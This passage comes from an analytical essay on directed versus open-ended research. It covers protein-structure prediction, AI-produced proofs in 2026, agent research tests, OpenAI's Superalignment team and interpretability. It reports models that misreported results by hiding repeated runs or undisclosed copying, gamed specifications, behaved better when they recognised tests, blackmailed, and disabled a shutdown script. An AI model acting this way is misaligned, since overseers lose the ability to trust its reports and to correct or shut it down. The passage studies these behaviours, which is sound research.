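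The model by Aghion and colleagues has the same sequence, but in that model the sequence depends on wages. In AI, directing research seems to have become worthwhile once managers were much more likely to be right about the method.

### A contest to predict protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Around 1960 Christian Anfinsen showed that an enzyme he had unfolded could refold by itself in a test tube, so the order of the amino acids must contain the information needed to find the shape. A computer could therefore, in principle, predict the shape from that order, but a chain can bend in far too many ways to try them all. The alternative was to measure the shape, usually with X-rays, which could take months or years for one protein.

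By the early 1990s several groups said they could predict shapes, but had usually tested their methods on proteins whose shapes were already public. Even an honest researcher can adjust a method until it reproduces a known answer. In 1994 the biologist John Moult and his colleagues began a contest, now called CASP, to prevent this. Every two years the organizers ask experimenters for proteins whose shapes they have measured, or are about to measure, but have not published. The organizers release only the amino acid sequences, and teams send in predictions within a few weeks. Independent assessors, who don't know which team made which prediction, then compare the predictions with the measured shapes.

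The main score runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted shape over the measured one, finds what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and averages the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, a little less than the width of a carbon atom.) If a prediction for a protein of 100 amino acids puts 50 of them within 1 ångström, 70 within 2, 90 within 4 and all 100 within 8, the prediction scores 77.5. Moult considered a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement. Because a roughly correct shape earns partial credit, teams could see that a method was improving long before it worked well.

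For years, most rounds of the contest showed little improvement on the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to use as a template. From 2006 to 2016, the best team's typical score on these proteins stayed at roughly 30 to 40. The contest couldn't supply new ideas, but its results made it clear when a new program was no better than earlier ones.

The first real advance came from evolutionary data. When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a mutation in one often requires a matching mutation in the other for the protein to keep working. Cheap gene sequencing let researchers compare versions of a protein from thousands of species, find pairs of amino acids that tended to change together, and infer that they were close in the folded protein. Some groups then treated the grid of possible contacts as an image and analyzed it with neural networks adapted from image recognition. On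 the hardest proteins, 27 percent of the best team's top predicted contacts were correct in 2014, 47 percent in 2016, and 70 percent in 2018.

### AlphaFold

DeepMind, an AI company in London owned by Google's parent, entered CASP for the first time in 2018. Its system, AlphaFold, used a neural network to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids, not just whether they touched. It produced good structures for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, compared with 14 for the next best team, and raised the typical score on such targets to nearly 60. Academic groups had been moving in the same direction, and some would probably have reached that level within a contest or two.

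The 2020 result was much further ahead of the field. The team had found that it couldn't improve the first design enough, so it had largely started again with a network that produced the positions of the atoms directly. The new version had a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87 on the hardest. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best team. Moult said that for single proteins the problem was in some sense solved. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

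AlphaFold was a mission-oriented project, so its success should not be counted as a victory for curiosity-driven research. DeepMind's leaders picked the problem, assigned a full-time team of biologists and engineers to it, and judged the team by its CASP scores. But they let the team choose its methods and drop the design that had just won. CASP did not direct its entrants' research, and AlphaFold drew on decades of results from investigators who had chosen their own questions.

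The score also influenced which problem got solved. CASP's main category tests predictions of a single fixed shape, and AlphaFold makes these very well. AlphaFold doesn't explain how a chain folds into that shape, and it is less reliable for proteins that move between several shapes.

### The Protein Structure Initiative

While CASP's teams tried to predict protein structures, the NIH tried to measure them on a large scale. Its Protein Structure Initiative ran from 2000 to 2015 and cost close to $900 million. Managers sorted known proteins into families, chose representatives of families with no known structure, and sent these proteins to automated laboratories for measurement. They expected biologists to model most other proteins by comparison with a measured relative. The initiative had a specified goal and method, and its progress was easy to count.

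The NIH program's results were impressive by its own measure. In 2006 John-Marc Chandonia and Steven Brenner reported that, over the previous year, centers of this kind in the US and abroad had solved about half of the structures that were the first in their protein family. The most efficient American center solved structures at a quarter of the usual cost. But the best traditional laboratories were about as efficient, even though they took on harder proteins. Other scientists also cited those laboratories' papers significantly more often. Many biologists complained that the centers were solving the structures of proteins nobody was studying, and the NIH let the program end.

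DeepMind later put that work to a use its planners hadn't foreseen when it trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that scientists have been filling since 1971. By 2018 the archive held roughly 140,000 structures. The initiative had contributed perhaps one in 20 of them, but its share of the unusual ones was higher. The initiative and similar centers also supplied most of the test proteins in several rounds of CASP, so a directed program provided many of the problems for an open-ended contest.

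It is uncertain how much AlphaFold needed those structures. Researchers who rebuilt it as a public program, OpenFold, trained one network on only 10,000 protein chains, about 8 percent of the data. Early in training it did nearly as well as a network trained on all the data, though it later fell behind. Losing one structure in 20 would therefore probably have made little difference, and the rest of the archive came mostly from laboratories that had picked their own proteins. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, providing much of the coverage the initiative had wanted.

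### Fixing the test and leaving the method open

ICOT's planners and DARPA's expert-system planners each committed to a method before anyone knew whether it would work. Their engineers could change chips, languages and schedules, but ICOT could not give up logic programming without giving up the Fifth Generation project. CASP's organizers did not commit to a method, so the contest could continue as teams dropped one approach for evolutionary data and later came to rely on neural networks.

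Leaving the method open can be slow and wasteful. CASP ran for 26 years before AlphaFold's result, and in a typical round many teams entered similar programs. A director who knew the right method in 1994 could have finished much sooner, but nobody knew it, and some of what it required didn't exist yet. The record in AI suggests that it is reasonable to start with a common test while experts still disagree about the method, and to direct the work heavily once small experiments can predict the results of large ones.

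A test like this also requires answers that people can get without using the methods being tested. Experimenters had measured CASP's proteins, people had labeled ImageNet's photographs, and anyone who understands English can write down what a speaker said. DARPA would have had much more trouble writing an answer key for its pilot's assistant. Two good pilots may respond differently to the same threat and both survive, and a simulator can score them only by its designers' assumptions about what an enemy would do.

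## AI systems working on open problems

CASP and ImageNet worked because teams that disagreed about methods accepted the same answers as correct. Mathematicians can go further, since a computer can check every step of a finished proof. In 2026 AI companies used their systems to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics and solved several. Other researchers gave similar systems open-ended questions in science and AI, where no computer could check the answer, and the systems did badly. In nearly all of this work, people chose the problem and left the system largely free to choose the approach. The difference in results therefore doesn't show whether free inquiry works better than direction, but it is good evidence about the effect of being able to check answers.

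### How Lean checks a proof

Most of the new proofs rely on Lean, a proof checker from 2013. Lean spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking by hand that proofs have always needed (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*, 2026). A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts every step, the theorem follows from the axioms, even if the proof is unusual.

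The kernel can't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but carelessly defines a prime as any odd number. The kernel would accept a one-line proof, because every even number is one plus an odd number. People therefore have to agree on the definitions first, as they already had for the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported on a project that wrote a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, more than a year before anyone had a proof.

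### Three proofs

The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes strays from its expected value. Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859, so mathematicians had agreed on this target long before AI companies existed. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, after about six weeks of work with the company's model, Claude.

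*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Their argument is based on Stepanov's method, which proved a similar statement about curves by using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Repeated zeros of this kind have no obvious meaning for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating them with a chain of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one group of symmetries to another. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

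The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean containing about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. If each had even a one-in-100,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance that all were sound would be about one in 3,600, so ordinary reading could not have given anyone much confidence in the proof. Lean's checker accepted every part, as did four kernels that other programmers had written independently. Two tools confirmed that the final theorem was Mathlib's own statement, unaltered. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof.

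In October, OpenAI targeted the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Its models found a proof on October 18, and a Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room a needle needs to turn, and mathematicians did not prove the three-dimensional case until 2025.

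The third problem was how quickly a computer can multiply two large *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026) recounts how OpenAI published a faster AI-generated method in October, which outside researchers then re-proved. In November the company added a proof that no method can get below 9/4, with the exponent formalized in Lean. For very large tables, doubling the size therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, even with the best method. OpenAI had asked what the exponent is, which allowed for this unexpected answer, whereas a request to prove that it is 2 would have been impossible to fulfill.

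Lean checks whether each step of a proof is correct, but not whether it brings the proof closer to the theorem. In this respect, searching for a proof resembles the robot maze that Lehman and Stanley built, where the program could detect the exit but had no information about which turns led to it. Lean rejects false steps immediately, whereas a referee might notice them only months later, so an AI system can build very long arguments without accumulating errors. The system still has to judge which lemmas are worth proving, and in these three cases the AI systems evidently did that well.

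### The mathematicians' objection

Many mathematicians were unhappy with this use of their problems. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, including Tao. It appeared on September 11, three days after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, and Tao was not opposed to the technology. He had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, according to *25 winners of math's ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* (Howlett).

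The signatories complain that a solution is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. When people did all the proving, solving a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, because nobody could do it without them. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas until they could teach them to students. An AI system can now supply the solution without anyone learning the idea behind it. This is Goodhart's law applied to a whole discipline, because solving famous problems stopped being a good sign of understanding once companies made it a target. The signatories also object to rushed announcements that leave no time to write up the method or credit earlier work.

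The Riemann proof, which came two months later, fits the description. When Alpöge released it, nobody could explain all of it, and he wrote that he had not mastered large parts of it. The Lean code had no comments, and the prose version he drafted with Claude was over 250,000 pages long. But a version of 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, appeared on November 25, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks. Alpöge plans a proper write-up and talks.

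Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, wrote a personal response in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have never fully understood. In his view, machine-checked proofs add to the available tools, and people can choose which ones are worth understanding. The Riemann hypothesis supports his view to some extent, because thousands of published results that assume it now hold without that assumption, whether or not their authors can follow the proof.

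In the same article, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, shares the medalists' view of what mathematics is for, but notes that universities have long hired people by counting their papers. The proxy had become a target well before AI companies took an interest in it. His point is a good argument for changing how universities reward mathematicians, but someone still needs to explain the new proofs. A company that picks a famous problem to demonstrate its model has less reason to pay for that explanation than for another proof.

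### Tests of open-ended research

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that comes fairly close, because the systems had a score to improve. Epoch started from a recent paper by human researchers on SDPO, a technique for refining a language model by having it learn from its own mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

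On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain. But it slowed training, and at equal training times it achieved 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from chance variation in the scores. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of one point between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5, which looks like progress. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Epoch's researchers had to check everything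 themselves, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the work.

Two newer models probably had the SDPO paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. The difficulty was therefore partly a shortage of ideas and partly trouble implementing an idea the models already had.

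Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score altogether in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that works on tables of data could detect that new data no longer resembled its training data. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days with $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

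The agents read the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments without trouble, and the reviewers thought their first hypotheses were sensible. They did worse when a hypothesis seemed to fail. In the second project, the agent tried six approaches in 14 hours and rejected each one after small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, with 110 hours still available. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap." In Manso's theory, explorers need to learn quickly when something has failed, but these agents concluded too quickly that their hypotheses had failed, from experiments too weak to show it.

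Automated reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting over. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the $3,000 in just over two days and began testing its best idea on a larger scale only after most of the money was gone. It did find a realistic dataset, but its paper had no new contribution either.

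*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test in the natural sciences. Ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, provided unpublished ideas for extending their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents each wrote a paper on each of 15 problems, and could read the conditions before starting. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check for honesty, most often because they described work the agent had never done or reported numbers that its own records contradicted. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers.

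GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so its lead may partly reflect bias toward its own papers, although such bias would make the overall result look too good rather than too bad. The standard was severe, since a paper failed if it missed a single condition. More surprisingly, no agent met the full standard even on the roughly half of the problems that had a clear number to improve, such as the speed of a method.

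### Why the results differ

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI systems can do on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Their view is not independent of the study by Kirgis and colleagues, because all three worked on it, and its core team includes known skeptics of runaway AI progress. The 2026 results show that the gap is large, but two rejected papers from one summer can't show that it is growing, and several things besides measurability could have caused it.

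The problems' difficulty for people is an unlikely cause. Mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, while researchers answered the questions in the two NeurIPS papers in months. But the effort was very different. Alpöge, an expert, worked with Claude for weeks, while the agents in the other tests had no expert to steer them. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since their agents left so much of their budgets unused. That is reasonable, but it doesn't address whether guidance would have helped. A specialist checking in after ten hours might have told the agent that its artificial data was too weak to reject anything.

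Some of the models were also old or restricted. Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model by the autumn, and Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, which may partly explain its poor result in Epoch's test. But newer models also fell short. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither model, nor any of four others, met Epoch's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch's own work.

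OpenAI has reported better results from inside the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how the model refined a smaller one from a fairly vague request. OpenAI says this saved its researchers several weeks. The work is useful but closer to the engineering that Kirgis and colleagues' agents did well than to the judgment they lacked. OpenAI also concedes that its figures on how heavily staff use AI don't directly measure research progress.

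Unreported failures are a more serious problem for the comparison. A company can try many theorems and announce only the ones it proves, while Kirgis and colleagues published both of their failures. If a company attempts 500 open problems and solves ten, the public sees only the ten successes, although the success rate is 2 percent. If the research agents had the same 2 percent chance on each paper, they would fail on both 96 percent of the time, and the two kinds of work would look completely different only because of selective reporting. The larger test is harder to explain this way, because at 2 percent the chance of 135 failures in a row is only about 7 percent, though attempts at the same problem are not fully independent. Selective reporting probably exaggerates the gap rather than creating it, and companies could settle the matter by publishing the problems their systems failed to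 solve.

Training is probably a large part of the explanation, but its effect is hard to separate from how easily results can be measured. Developers can let a model attempt mathematical problems millions of times and reward it automatically whenever a checker accepts the answer. They have no equally reliable way to reward good judgment about which experiment to run next. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that an automated reviewer could fill this gap if it could distinguish good research from bad. Their own reviewers rejected every draft, but both papers were poor, so it is unclear whether the reviewers recognized poor work or would have rejected anything. Models trained against such a reviewer might learn to get its approval without doing better research.

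The best results came where the measure of success was hardest to cheat, which is a stricter condition than having a measure. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Fable cut the record time for training a small image classifier from 1.98 seconds to 1.83. Training time is a very fast and simple measure, but Fable also bent the rules, and people had to regrade much of its work to find the real improvement. In Epoch's test, the score was noisier and each trial was far more expensive, and the models found it easier to exploit luck than to invent a better technique. A proof in Lean can't pass by luck, and once people have agreed on the statement, there is very little left to exploit.

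In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in November that the abilities AI systems need for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests as models improve. If newer systems begin to pass these tests without a better automatic check on research quality, measurability mattered less than these results suggest, and the prospects for AI systems doing alignment research would be considerably better.

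## Alignment programs so far

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its best-known alignment program, a team called Superalignment that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and then run it on a very large scale.

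OpenAI chose the problem and the deadline and left the methods to its Superalignment team. Success would have been much harder to recognize than a Moon landing. Sutskever and Leike wrote that a solution would have to convince other machine-learning and safety researchers, but those researchers already disagreed about what counted as evidence. The deadline could therefore have passed without agreement on whether the team had met it.

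### What Superalignment produced

The team's main paper, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in December 2023, dealt with an obstacle to the whole plan. People train AI models partly by judging their answers, but they may be unable to judge a system that knows more than they do. Nobody could test this directly, so the team used a weak AI model in place of the human judge. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labeled the answers to a set of questions, and the researchers trained the far stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistaken ones.

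In the experiment, GPT-4 was trained on a weaker model's answers and could have learned to copy its mistakes. When training also rewarded confidence in its own answers, GPT-4 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the weaker model but below its own full ability. The method failed on the human preference data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The experiment also leaves out part of the real problem, because a future system may be much better at imitating human mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating those of a weaker model.

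OpenAI also offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers, but the team lasted only ten months. Sutskever left in May 2024. Leike resigned the same week, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI then moved the team's roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

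### The missing computing power

OpenAI announced the team with a promise of "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that the team never received anything close to that. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. One said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike's public statement that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" supports their account.

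The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20 percent. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. The team might have been entitled to 20,000 of them in each of the four years, to 5,000 a year, or to 1,000 a year for three years and 17,000 in the last. Its first-year share could therefore vary by a factor of 20. OpenAI had tied the promise to the computing power it held in 2023, so if its supply grew tenfold by 2027, even 20,000 chips would be 2 percent of the total.

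The team officially had a four-year horizon, but its most important resource was computing power, and OpenAI reassessed its computing budgets every quarter.

This is good evidence about how far researchers can rely on a sponsor's promise. Manso's contract for encouraging exploration works only if the employer is bound by it, and Aghion and colleagues doubted that a firm could credibly promise to leave its researchers alone. OpenAI's products needed the same kind of chips as its safety research, so its managers always had a reason to break their promise. The team also seems to have depended on Ilya Sutskever's influence. Kahn's sources thought that only he could win arguments about chips, and he never returned to work after voting to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after that, though one said it had existed from the start.

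The case is very weak evidence about directed research. The team had about a fifth of its planned time and far less than its promised computing power, so its end doesn't show whether the full amounts would have been enough. Researchers who chose their own questions would have depended on the same managers for computing power. Naming a figure did help outsiders find out that OpenAI had fallen short. Kahn would have had much less to check if the company had only promised to support good safety research.

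Work on automated alignment research continued after the Superalignment team ended. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten failures, such as deception. The agents' best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can already measure, which excludes most of the problems Superalignment was meant to solve.

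Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn understood this as a plan to focus on models already in development and theorize less about future ones. Interpretability researchers moved in a similar direction over the next two years, for reasons more to do with the research itself.

### Taking a network apart

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Its most ambitious researchers hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks by describing every step of the calculation in terms a person can follow. With a complete description, a developer could look for a plan to deceive people before the system acted on it.

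Researchers work from activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next. They can't interpret each number on its own, because a network seems to represent more concepts than it has numbers to hold them, which researchers call superposition. The same number might rise for legal contracts, French text and questions about cooking.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to undo the mixing. It has a long list of patterns, usually much longer than the list of activations, and describes any set of activations as a combination of just a few of them. It then tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description. If *x* is the original list and *y* is the rebuilt one, training looks for patterns that minimize

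‖*x* − *y*‖² + *λ* × (the sum of the strengths of the patterns used).

The squared distance between *x* and *y* is the reconstruction error. The sum of the strengths is a penalty for using many patterns at once, and *λ* sets its weight.

Suppose a layer passes on the numbers 1.0, 3.1 and 0.9. The autoencoder has learned a pattern (1, 0, 1) that appears in French text, a pattern (0, 1, 0) that appears in contracts, and several others. It describes the numbers as French at strength 1 and contract at strength 3, and rebuilds them as 1, 3 and 1. The reconstruction error is 0² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Someone who has checked which texts produce each pattern can read the three numbers as a contract in French.

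Real networks have thousands of activations in each layer. In June 2024, weeks after Superalignment ended, OpenAI published research in which members of the team had trained an autoencoder with 16 million patterns on GPT-4's activations. When they ran GPT-4 on the activations the autoencoder rebuilt, it did about as well as a model trained with a tenth as much computing power, so the patterns evidently left out a lot of the information in the original activations.

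### A year of improving the wrong score

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 1, 2025) announced that the team had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. The team thought it had made serious tactical errors, chiefly in how it measured progress.

The team had judged its autoencoders by their reconstruction error for a given number of active patterns. It found designs with lower error, but couldn't say how much the improvement mattered. Reducing the error to zero would have been very valuable, but looked unattainable. If one autoencoder misses 20 percent of a network's activity and a better one misses 15 percent, either could still completely miss a plan to deceive the user that makes up 1 percent of the activity.

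Nanda and colleagues learned far more by trying to use autoencoders for specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that autoencoders would improve probes, which are simple classifiers that use a network's activations to detect something such as a harmful request. They expected a probe that used only a few readable patterns to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly when researchers used them to make a model forget selected knowledge.

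Autoencoders did better at finding things that nobody had thought to look for. In one project, two researchers studying false answers came across patterns that were active when a model recognized the person or thing in a question. They could make the model invent facts about something unfamiliar, or say "I don't know" to an easy question, by strengthening or weakening these patterns. But when researchers already knew what they wanted to find, they usually did better by collecting examples of it. The team concluded that autoencoders were useful, but not useful enough to justify the work going into them.

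Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) still called the tool valuable in the June *Circuits Updates*, and were working on a new version in an Anthropic program. Even so, DeepMind's account of its own mistake is convincing, partly because the team had no reason to invent it. The mistake resembles ICOT's pursuit of inferences per second, but DeepMind's team noticed sooner because it also tested its tools on practical problems.

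### A misbehavior rate of zero

Nanda and colleagues take their main example from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misbehavior had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it noticed it was being tested.

A team under Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, then tried to suppress the model's awareness of being tested with a steering vector. Researchers make such a vector by taking the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts. They can then add it to the model's activations, or subtract it, during another task. When Lindsey's team subtracted the vector for test awareness, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. Sparse autoencoders gave no better results than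 this vector, which came from a single pair of prompts.

The true rate is still unknown. It may be higher than 8 percent, because the vector suppressed only part of the model's awareness, or lower, because the vector could contain other concepts that make a model behave badly. Nanda and colleagues doubt that it does, but think researchers always have to check. In either case, a developer who had believed the first result would have stopped looking for a problem.

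CD4 counts misled HIV doctors in a related way, but counting immune cells doesn't change how they behave. An alignment test that works on one model may stop working on the next simply because that model is better at recognizing tests.

### Proxy tasks and the two-week limit

To avoid fooling themselves again, Nanda and colleagues now start with what they call a North Star, a goal that would clearly help make very capable future systems safe. They then pick a proxy task they can attempt on a current model. They consider a proxy good if success on it would persuade them they were closer to the goal.

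| Goal | Proxy task | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop future models from acting differently when tested | Suppress a current model's awareness of being tested | The method may itself cause misbehavior |
| Find hidden goals in powerful future systems | Train a model to have a secret goal and see whether researchers who don't know it can find it | Researchers may find it by searching for odd training documents, which a real case might not offer |
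| Detect deception by future systems | Catch a current model lying about having faked a test result | A detector may learn to catch open admissions and miss strategic lies |

Researchers disagree about which proxies to trust. Nanda and colleagues prefer problems that arise naturally in the newest models, and distrust open-ended exploration of artificial models, which may have quirks that no real system shares. One commenter on their post thought artificial models were often the better guide. Researchers can currently extract secrets from a model by making it begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is." A smarter model would probably notice the trick. The commenter suggested teaching a current model to expect it, which would reveal more about future systems than another success on a model that doesn't. Nanda and colleagues' objection is weaker for a narrow question like this one,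 because the researchers know exactly which feature of a future system they are imitating.

With a proxy task in hand, Nanda and colleagues are free to use any method, and they try the simplest ones first. They once investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused, because it had been told to finish a set of math problems and also to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. They had no need to look inside the network. (Other researchers later found that some OpenAI models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.)

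Some projects start with open exploration instead of a proxy task. Researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, which DeepMind's team aims to keep to about two weeks. They then look for an objective way to test what they have found, even if that only means checking a prediction that a certain change to the model will have a certain effect. If they can't find one, they should normally drop the project, though they may extend it once with a second time limit.

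One exploratory project compared a model trained to reason step by step with the ordinary model it was built from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and went back to correct itself. The ordinary model could also correct itself fairly well once someone had written "Wait" for it, so perhaps it was only missing the ability to tell when to do so. To test this, the researchers had the ordinary model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. The researchers came up with the test after they had the idea, which Nanda and colleagues consider perfectly acceptable.

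Two weeks is a very short review horizon, but failing a review at DeepMind is less of a threat than early termination was to the lemonade-stand players, because the researchers keep their jobs and may try another approach to the same problem. The arrangement is close to the quick feedback that Manso argues for. The same rule would have very different effects if a funder used it to decide who got paid.

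Some good ideas will also have nothing to show after two weeks, just as a promising route through the robot maze may look like a failure at the first check. Nanda and colleagues accept that some research, such as designing new kinds of network, needs a longer time limit. They think researchers more often spend months on an idea that leads nowhere than give up on a good one too soon. They offer no figures for this, but it matches their own experience with autoencoders.

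### Lindsey's more exploratory practice

For comparison, Lindsey told Nanda and colleagues how his own team of five works. The team starts with an interesting question or an odd behavior and tries one tool after another until it understands what is going on. He finds objective tasks useful for confirming a result at the end but not very helpful along the way, and he is wary of concentrating on them.

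One of his projects, led by Christina Lu, began with the question of what the "Assistant" is, the character a chatbot plays when it talks to users. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal. They then found that the main way a model's activations varied between characters seemed to track how much the model was acting as the Assistant. This gave them something to test, such as whether keeping that measure high would make a model harder to manipulate. Nanda and colleagues concede that the project might have made no progress if the team had insisted on a proxy task from the start. Under DeepMind's usual limit, the project would have needed at least one extension.

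The work on Sonnet 4.5 also began with curiosity. Lindsey's team steered the model toward believing it was in real use to see what would happen, and it blackmailed people more often. Several other steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't increase blackmail, so the team had to explore further to understand the difference. Lindsey pointed out that a higher rate of misbehavior would be a terrible target, since researchers could reach it just by making the model worse.

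DeepMind's team chose a result that Lindsey's team found by experimenting freely as its leading example of a proxy task. The research had a purpose because Anthropic needed to know whether its tests still worked, but nobody told Lindsey's team how to find out. As with the discovery of *src*, advocates of either kind of research could cite the result in support of their approach.

Nanda and colleagues attribute Lindsey's success partly to good judgment and partly to access. His team is often among the first to look inside a new model, so almost anything it tries may reveal something. A student working on an old public model is much less likely to discover something by chance, and has more reason to set a time limit on exploration. This explanation is plausible, and it makes Lindsey's results weak evidence of how well free exploration would work for everyone else.

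### Anthropic's shift

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities. Its main aim had long been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team now focused more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still did some basic science on how models think and how training in one situation affects their behavior in others.

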